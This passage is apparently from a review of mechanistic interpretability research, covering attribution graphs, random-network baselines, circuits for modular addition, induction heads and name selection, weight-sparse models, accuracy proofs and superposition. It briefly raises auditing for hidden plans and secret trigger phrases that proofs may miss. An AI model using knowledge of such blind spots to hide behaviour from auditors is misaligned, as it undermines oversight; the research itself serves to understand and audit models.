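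Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The graphs leave out how the model decides where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that information from option B led to the answer "B", but not how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened in the attention shares. Error nodes can also hide important steps. When the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why it refused. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though a model sometimes makes up an answer because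 its "can't answer" features have been suppressed.

The replacement model may also reach the same output as the original model in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same changes to both models and comparing the effects. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graph's predictions of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects measured by ablation. When a replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model ran without any error corrections, it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.

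Interventions such as the Sacramento swap are therefore essential, but coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layers where this had the largest effect. Their procedure also held earlier layers at preset values, so some of the predicted effects inside the network were bound to appear. Changes in the model's answer are better evidence, because the procedure doesn't determine them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets outsiders make and test such graphs for popular open-weight models.

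### Labels that depend on the examples

Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for arithmetic features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, a rare case where they could test a complete set of inputs. They had labelled one feature "sum ends in 5" after reading ordinary texts that activated it. It actually detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, such as 36 + 59, and not other sums ending in 5, such as 32 + 43. For other features, the researchers struggled to tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or whether those numbers were just common in the dataset.

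*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that Bolukbasi and colleagues reported illusions of this type for single neurons in 2021. Nobody can list every input relevant to a feature related to refusals, so the feature's label can only be as good as the sample of texts it is based on.

Anthropic tested how well features' labels predict their effects. The researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which would change the model's answer to a given prompt if suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5. Given only the texts that activated each feature most, the usual basis for labels, it scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. It scored 0.355 when it also saw the output words each feature promoted and the later features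 it fed into. The sample was small, and the researchers chose the groups to be hard.

### Tidy results from untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis ran many tests without correcting for chance. Among 1,000 tests where there is no real effect, about 50 will pass a 5% threshold.

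*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an equivalent example for language models. A probe on the activations of BERT, an early language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative better than chance, even though the network's weights were random. Activations in a random network still carry information about the words in a review, so a probe can learn which activation patterns go with "awful". The paper proposes running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network. If a probe scores 85% on the trained network and 75% on the random one, training accounts for at most 10 percentage points of its accuracy.

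SAEs have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used the description to judge which words activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions. When the researchers fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token, the scores fell to near chance.

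The features themselves differed, though. Most features in the random networks responded to only one or a few words, while those in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The descriptions may have been accurate in both cases, but a high score doesn't show that a feature came from training. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how many of the features going into a computation affect each feature coming out. This measure does distinguish trained networks from random ones, because the connections were always much sparser in the trained networks.

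Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In different versions, they froze the feature directions, froze the weights that determine when each feature is active, or let the directions move only a little from random starting points. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%. The version that let directions move a little did allow some learning, since up to 36% of each direction's squared length could come from training. But the gaps should have been much larger if learning good directions were essential for high scores.

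### Several explanations that fit equally well

Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR. XOR outputs 1 only if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is "at least one input is 1, but not both". Another is "the first but not the second, or the second but not the first". Both methods always give the same answer, though they use different steps.

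The researchers ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each allowed 536 different assignments of logical steps to neurons, for more than 45,000 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate formulas and looked for neurons that behaved like the steps in each. In interchange interventions, 159 matches scored perfectly, including some for each formula. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations based on sub-networks rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that had to learn several logical functions at once had fewer explanations.

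This problem is called non-identifiability, meaning that the tests don't determine a single explanation. It arises partly because running a sub-network alone tests only whether it can produce the behavior by itself, and a network with spare neurons has many parts that can. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't reduce their candidates to one. The problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently.

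A pragmatist can reply that a unique explanation is unnecessary, provided the rival explanations agree wherever people rely on them. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and predict the same results. But as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, explanations that fit the observed data equally well can diverge on new data, and safety claims are often about inputs nobody has tested.

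### Components that compensate

Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later head raises the total to 3 if it falls short. In a normal run, the later head adds nothing. If a researcher removes the first head, the later head adds 3 and the score stays the same. The first head's necessity is therefore 0, although it produced the whole score in the normal run. McGrath and colleagues called this kind of self-repair the hydra effect in 2023, after the mythical monster that grew new heads.

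An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant. In this example, the researcher could find the backup by recording the later head's activation during the ablation, or by removing both heads together, but in a large model nobody knows in advance which combinations to try. Ameisen and colleagues argue that necessity is too strict a standard, because several mechanisms often contribute to an answer in parallel. When a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features for Jordan and features for sports in general both make "basketball" a more likely answer, and each matters even if the other might have been enough.

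### Predictions and known answers

According to Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, most interpretability studies invent their own evaluations, which makes methods hard to compare. Barez and colleagues propose several common tests, including one of whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do on new inputs:

usefulness = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

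If people are right 60% of the time without an explanation and 62% of the time with it, the explanation improves their accuracy by two percentage points, however convincing it sounds. The new inputs must be ones that researchers didn't use to develop the explanation. The survey also recommends checking that a result holds when researchers reword the prompts or repeat the analysis with a different random seed, and reporting failures as well as successes.

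Some of this testing uses shared benchmarks. MIB tests whether methods find the components that cause a behaviour, AxBench tests steering, and RAVEL tests whether a method can isolate one concept well enough to edit it alone. Benchmarks need baselines too. On RAVEL's editing test, the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72.

The most direct check is to test the method on a system whose right answer is known, such as a model organism or artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors of 100 entries from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all the features were equally common, one of four SAE designs recovered 99.9% of them, and the other three recovered almost none. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more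 common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but the best recovered 43% of the true features and the others only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, so an auditor who relied on such an SAE could easily miss a feature for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

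## What has been worked out in full in small models?

For a few small networks, and a few narrow behaviours of larger ones, researchers have traced the computation from input to output and tested nearly every step. Even so, "in full" overstates what they have worked out. *AlgZoo*, a set of test networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, contains models with 8 to 1,408 weights, and the largest one that ARC's researchers think they more or less understand has 32. By the standard of *AlgZoo*, the field is not close to fully understanding the rest. The best-known explanations concern much bigger networks, and each has gaps.

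### Adding numbers by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113, which means that the count returns to 0 on reaching 113, much as a clock starts again after 12. The model had four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 227,000 weights. Its input was a, b and an equals sign, and its output was a score for each of the 113 possible answers.

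The researchers found that the model treats each number as an angle. In a simpler example with a modulus of 5, a full turn has five steps of 72°, so 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is the same direction as 144°, or two steps, so 3 + 4 is 2 modulo 5.

The model stores each angle as a cosine and a sine and combines them using two standard identities:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

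sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 3 and 4, the cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and the sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The first identity gives −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81 and the second gives −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59, which are the cosine and sine of 144°. To score a possible answer c with angle C, the model computes

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

This reaches its maximum of 1 when C points in the same direction as A + B. The output weights can store cos C and sin C because both values are fixed for each answer.

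| Possible answer to 3 + 4 | Score with steps of 72° | Score with steps of 144° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The table also shows why one circle isn't enough. With steps of 72°, the right answer beats its neighbours by only 0.69. With a modulus of 113, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost the same as the right one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the model solves this by doing the same addition on several circles with different step sizes. The right answer scores highest on every circle, but the runners-up differ from circle to circle, so adding the scores widens the gap. Nanda and colleagues' model used five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360°/113.

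Several tests support this account. A sum of five cosines, one per circle, explained 95% of the variance in the model's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The weights from the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle. When the researchers removed those ten directions from the neuron activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a model that gives every answer the same probability.

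This explanation did not cover how the MLP carries out the multiplication in the identities, given that each neuron only adds up its inputs and applies ReLU. Nanda and colleagues did show that 433 of the 512 neurons roughly follow formulas built from products of sines and cosines, and that replacing these neurons with the formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, analysed the MLP step in related models, which add modulo 59 and always give each number an attention share of one half. These models average the two points on the circle. In the example above, the midpoint between 216° and 288° lies in the direction of 252°, and the MLP step doubles this to 504°, which is again the correct angle. To double the angle, each neuron in effect contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, and the total area depends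 on the doubled angle in the required way. The method works badly when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and barely indicates a direction. The models compensate with extra circles at twice the main frequencies.

Researchers call this the "pizza" algorithm and the original one the "clock" algorithm. Two networks can therefore learn the same task in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings was enough to produce different circuits. Even so, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric approach in an image-generating model that learned to add from pictures.

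### Why the model suddenly generalised

Nanda and colleagues trained their model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Once the researchers knew which frequencies the finished model used, they could go back to earlier versions and measure how much each one relied on them. They calculated the loss with only those frequencies left in the scores (restricted loss) and the loss on the training pairs with only those frequencies removed (excluded loss). Training turned out to have three phases:

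- **Memorisation, up to pass 1,400.** The model learned the training pairs without using the final frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, passes 1,400 to 9,400.** Ordinary training and test losses barely changed. But excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which means that the model was gradually replacing memorised answers with rotation.
- **Cleanup, passes 9,400 to 14,000.** The memorising parts disappeared, and the loss on unseen pairs dropped suddenly.

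Weight decay, a training rule that here shrinks every weight by 0.1% at each step, seems to cause the jump. With no other updates, a weight falls to 37% of its original size in 1,000 steps. Rotation solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the models never made the jump.

The seemingly sudden change was therefore the end of a gradual one that the usual loss curves didn't show. Detecting such gradual changes would help people spot dangerous abilities before they appear, but the two measures depend on knowing the finished circuit, and the researchers still couldn't predict when the jump would come. Explaining one small model with a single task also took a lot of manual work.

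### Two heads that continue a pattern

After the text "blue cup red pen blue", an induction head makes "cup" more likely to come next by using an earlier head's record of which token came before each one. The scores in this table are invented.

| Position | Token | Record added by the earlier head | Induction head's attention score from the final "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | none | 0 |
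| 2 | cup | "blue" came before | 6 |
| 3 | red | "cup" came before | 0 |
| 4 | pen | "red" came before | 0 |
| 5 | blue | "pen" came before | 0 |

Only the key at position 2 matches the query from the final "blue", so softmax gives that position e⁶ / (e⁶ + 4), or 99%, of the attention. If full attention to a token adds 5 points to its score, "cup" gains 4.95 points, and its probability relative to tokens whose scores the head doesn't change rises by a factor of about 140.

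A one-layer model can't use this mechanism, because the key at "cup" would contain no information about the word before it. The rule doesn't depend on which words the text contains, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases are no help. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raises that following token's score.

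Olsson and colleagues then asked whether induction heads explain in-context learning, the ability to predict later tokens better by using earlier ones. They measured it in 34 transformers as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved sharply early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement also happened at that time. Ablating induction heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning.

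"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads, including ones that match similar rather than identical tokens, account for most in-context learning in models of every size. The evidence was strong and causal for small attention-only models but mostly correlational for large models, where something else that changes at the same point in training could explain the correlation.

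*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later added some causal evidence. Ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance performance on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

Researchers also now have a partial theory of how the heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training can move the weights of a simplified two-layer transformer in only 19 independent directions. In their experiments, three of these accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The training time needed for the head to appear grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context made it about four times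 as long.

### Choosing a name in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed early explanation of a behaviour in a model trained on ordinary text. The model is GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and about 124 million weights. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". A simple rule for this task is to find the names, discard any that appear twice and output the one left.

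Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, replacing the signal from one attention head to another with its value on a different sentence. They identified 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | What the heads do in this example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repetition |
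| Induction heads | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first, and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | Pass this signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over if the name mover heads stop working |

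The S stands for "subject", here John. These heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

In the full model, the right name scored 3.56 points higher than the wrong one on average, which makes it about 35 times as likely. The researchers then replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the difference, or 3.10 points.

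But a circuit can perform well and still omit parts that the model uses. To check, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and compared the effects. The two stayed close when they removed random heads or a whole group. The circuit failed the hardest test, in which they searched for the heads whose removal would make the two differ most. Some sets left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 points apart, nearly as much as the original difference.

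Self-repair caused some of the trouble. When the researchers knocked out all three name mover heads, eight backup heads replaced them, so the logit difference fell by only 5%. The researchers also didn't explain the MLP steps, although the model can't do the task if all the MLP steps after the first are removed. They couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, either.

The explanation predicted that if the model relies on repetition to reject a name, mentioning Mary twice should lead to more errors. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. Researchers still use the task as a benchmark, for example in *Reading Task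 Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which looks at the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

### Models trained with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make circuits easier to find by training models in which most weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many entries of the residual stream.

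The OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code. Most had 8 layers and a stream of 2,048 entries. For each of 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

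One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP step produces two signals at the opening mark. The first is positive for both types of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key to attend to the opening mark, and the second as its value to copy the mark's type to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes (such as neurons and entries of the residual stream) and 9 connections. The model did the task nearly perfectly using only this circuit, and did it badly when the researchers removed the circuit and left the rest of the model intact.

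In another task, the model has to close a list with either one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. The average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of open brackets. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 40 give 0.05, the same as one in 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also got it to close two brackets instead of one by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability made errors on long lists too, which suggests that they count in a similar way.

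This is better evidence of understanding than a circuit that only reproduces known behaviour, but it covers very little. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. Even the main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses only 9 of them.

Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the approach to produce a leading model. With model size fixed, removing more weights made circuits simpler but predictions worse. Larger models improved the trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

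They also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, using small networks that translate between their activations. In a preliminary result on 4-layer models, changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating that change to the dense model made the dense model much more likely to use the other mark. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in dense models.

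### Proving how accurate a model is

Ablations test only the inputs that researchers try, whereas a proof can cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head, no MLP step and about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

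The models attend mostly to large numbers and copy what they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The input 30, 30, 30, 31 is a hard case because the smaller number appears three times and is only 1 less than the largest. The three 30s together get 3 ÷ 3.4, or about 0.9 times as much attention as the 31, so the model should still answer 31. If this description were exact, one short calculation would replace tests on a vast number of inputs.

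Because it isn't exact, a valid proof has to assume the worst about everything the description leaves out. The result is a lower bound, an accuracy that the model is certain to reach. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of proving one:

| Type of proof | Understanding it uses | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | None | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
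| Cubic | How attention and the direct path from input to output combine | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The names describe how the amount of computation grows with the number of possible tokens. The cubic proof saves work by checking only inputs with at most three different numbers. For the input 7, 12, 40, 25, it checks simpler inputs such as 7, 7, 40, 25 and 12, 12, 40, 25. If the model gets all of these right, the mathematics of softmax guarantees that it gets the original right too. Running every input would take about four million times as much computation as this proof, and the accuracy the proof guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

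The sub-cubic proof cuts the compute by another factor of 16 but guarantees much less. Among proofs of this type, the guarantee was stronger for models whose attention really did depend almost entirely on size. Researchers can therefore use proofs to grade explanations, since a good explanation gives a short proof with a strong guarantee.

The main obstacle was that small errors add up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each either +0.01 or −0.01. They mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about 0.1. But a proof that doesn't account for how they combine has to allow for a sum of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Such errors could grow further in models with more layers. The researchers also had to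 write the proofs by hand for one toy task.

Later work has extended the method, though not to a full language model. Yip and colleagues proved meaningful error bounds for the MLP step of their addition models without running the models on every pair of numbers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to build a proof from a crosscoder instead of writing it by hand. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs the activations of many layers from one set of features. In a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories, this approach gave meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model, partly because several features often affect the same neuron.

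Two other projects offer weaker guarantees for larger models. *BlockCert* (2025) calculates an error bound for each block of TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion weights. Its guarantee for the whole model depends on errors measured on sample prompts and on an unproved assumption about how much each block can magnify an error. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a mechanism observed on one input also operates on every input within a set distance of it. The proof does not cover inputs further away, such as a prompt with an untested secret trigger phrase.

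## Do findings from small models hold in large ones?

Qwen3-8B has about a million times as many weights as the transformers in Gross and colleagues' proofs, and some current models have more than a hundred times as many as Qwen3-8B. Saying that a small-model result carries over to models of that size can mean that the same method works on them, the same pattern recurs, the same circuit is present, or a safety property still holds. Any one of these can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

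| What might carry over | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A method | Activation patching finds the components behind a behaviour | The method gives results on the large model that pass the usual controls |
| A recurring pattern | Induction heads form during training | Many separately trained models of different sizes show it, and interventions confirm it in some large ones |
| A particular circuit | A model adds numbers by rotation | Researchers trace the same steps in the large model, and changing them has the predicted effects |
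| A safety property | A model does not hide its plans | Tests on the large model itself, including inputs chosen to break the property |

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

In 2023 most known circuits came from models no bigger than GPT-2 small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, over 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. They gave it four-option questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school and professional knowledge, and studied how the model produces the correct letter once it has identified the correct answer.

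Researchers couldn't have found this circuit in a smaller Chinchilla model, because the smaller ones couldn't do the task. The model with 7 billion weights scored 26% when it had to give the letter of the answer, about the same as guessing, and 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers. The model with 70 billion weights scored 68% on letters and 65% on text.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the researchers could calculate how much each attention head and MLP step directly added to the right letter's score. Of these 5,200 components, 45 supplied 80% of the positive contributions. As a check, they ran the model on one question and replaced the outputs of all 45 with their outputs from a question with a different answer. The model then mostly gave the second question's letter.

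The most interesting of the 45 heads were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and raise its score. Their queries depend on earlier heads that collect information from the text of that option. After subtracting averages, Lieberum and colleagues could compress the queries and keys to three dimensions with no loss of performance on these questions. Three dimensions are the fewest in which four points can all be the same distance apart, and the keys for A, B, C and D formed a tetrahedron.

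The heads seemed to identify "the nth item in the list", so the researchers tested this by changing the prompts. New separators between the options made no real difference. But when random letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A to D, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the effect on the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the whole model did badly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads therefore respond partly to an option's place in the list and partly to the letters A to D.

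The methods worked on a model of this size, but the resulting explanation was reliable only for the kind of question used to develop it. The two components with the largest direct effects also had much smaller effects when the researchers patched them and let the change affect the rest of the model, and nobody knew why.

### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The small transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied added numbers by turning them into angles. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a large language model, adds two-digit numbers with a mixture of learned rules of thumb and lookup tables. This suggests that the small models' method isn't the natural way for a transformer to add.

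For 36 + 59, some features estimate the rough size of the sum. Others, including one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, compute its last digit. If the estimate is from 88 to 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95.

The two tasks differ enough to explain the different solutions. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, so a lookup table is small. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 pairs, and Nanda and colleagues trained their model with weight decay, which penalised memorising them. Haiku also learned arithmetic as a tiny part of learning to predict text, while the small model learned only modular addition.

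The comparison is less clear-cut because the two studies described their models with different tools. The transcoder behind an attribution graph keeps few features active at once, so it would tend to split even a smooth rotation into separate cases that look like entries in a table. Researchers would have to look for circles in Haiku directly to find out whether any underlie these cases. Either way, the small-model circuit did not reliably predict what researchers would see in Haiku.

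### Patterns that recur

General patterns have held up better in large models than particular circuits have. Induction heads appeared in many kinds of transformers, though the evidence about their role is weaker in large ones. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that paths through their graphs of Haiku usually start with features for particular tokens, pass through more abstract features, and end with features that promote particular output words. Elhage and colleagues had described the same order in smaller models.

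*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that independently trained language models have residual stream entries with similar responses, though the match is only partial. Theory gives no reason to expect this, since a rotated residual stream would work just as well and no single entry needs to mean anything. One possible reason is that an entry sometimes gets most of its input from a few MLP neurons and so responds to similar inputs, but the paper leaves testing this explanation to future work.

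### Superposition in a toy model

Superposition is the small-model finding with the greatest influence on how researchers study large models. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated it in a network that has to squeeze a list of features x through a smaller number of dimensions and then rebuild it:

h = Wx,  y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature. Training adjusts W and b to make y as close to x as possible.

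Suppose there are five features, each either absent (0) or present (1), and h has only two entries. Five directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other, but they can point to the corners of a pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart. Each direction has length 1.2, and every entry of b is −0.45. The table shows the five entries of Wᵀh, then the output after the network adds b and sets negative results to zero.

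| Features present | Wᵀh | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45, 0.45, −1.17, −1.17, 0.45 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.89, 1.89, −0.72, −2.34, −0.72 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.28, 0.89, 0.28, −0.72, −0.72 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly. Its neighbours on the pentagon pick up 0.45 each, which is called interference, and the bias removes it. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the network outputs the right features too strongly. When features 1 and 3 are both present, it outputs feature 2, which is absent, and misses the two that are present.

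The model can give two features a dimension each and lose the other three, or it can store all five and make errors when two or more are present at once. Storing all five works better when features rarely coincide. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the others, two or more are present on 81% of inputs, so errors are frequent. If each is present 5% of the time, two or more are present on only 2.3% of inputs.

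Trained networks behaved this way. When features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon. A network in superposition can still leave some features out, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes for a version of this setup in which every feature matters equally.

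Real models have thousands of dimensions, which makes the tradeoff much better. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so interference between any two can be slight.

Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, and superposition is one possible cause. In the pentagon, the first entry of h rises for features 1, 2 and 5 and falls for 3 and 4, so anyone who recorded only that entry would see it respond to all five. But *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons store two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere.

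The toy model's creators were careful on this point. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### How the field moved away from neurons

Three lines of evidence, all from small or old networks, persuaded many researchers that single neurons were the wrong thing to study. In the image classifier InceptionV1, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, apparently in a form that later layers could recover. The toy model then showed that such packing was possible. In 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the person rating it couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

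Large models seemed to have the same problem. In 2022, an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal for this research, described polysemantic MLP neurons as a major obstacle to understanding large models. In 2023, an OpenAI project found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

The remedy was to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features that superposition had supposedly mixed. Bricken and colleagues justified this by citing the toy model's result that superposition can arise naturally in training. Templeton and colleagues also started from the superposition hypothesis when they applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. In July 2026, the overview *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* still gave superposition as the reason MLP layers are hard to interpret.

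In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use only k neurons. The number of neurons a probe needs to detect a feature suggests whether the feature has its own neuron or is spread over many. They found many features spread over combinations of neurons in early layers, but some higher-level features in middle layers seemed to have their own neurons.

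### The case for neurons in 2026

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence, some of which he helped produce. He now thinks that no later neuron in InceptionV1 uses the combination of dog neurons that was thought to encode the car. This was also the only circuit of its kind that the researchers had published, and he knows of no other example since.

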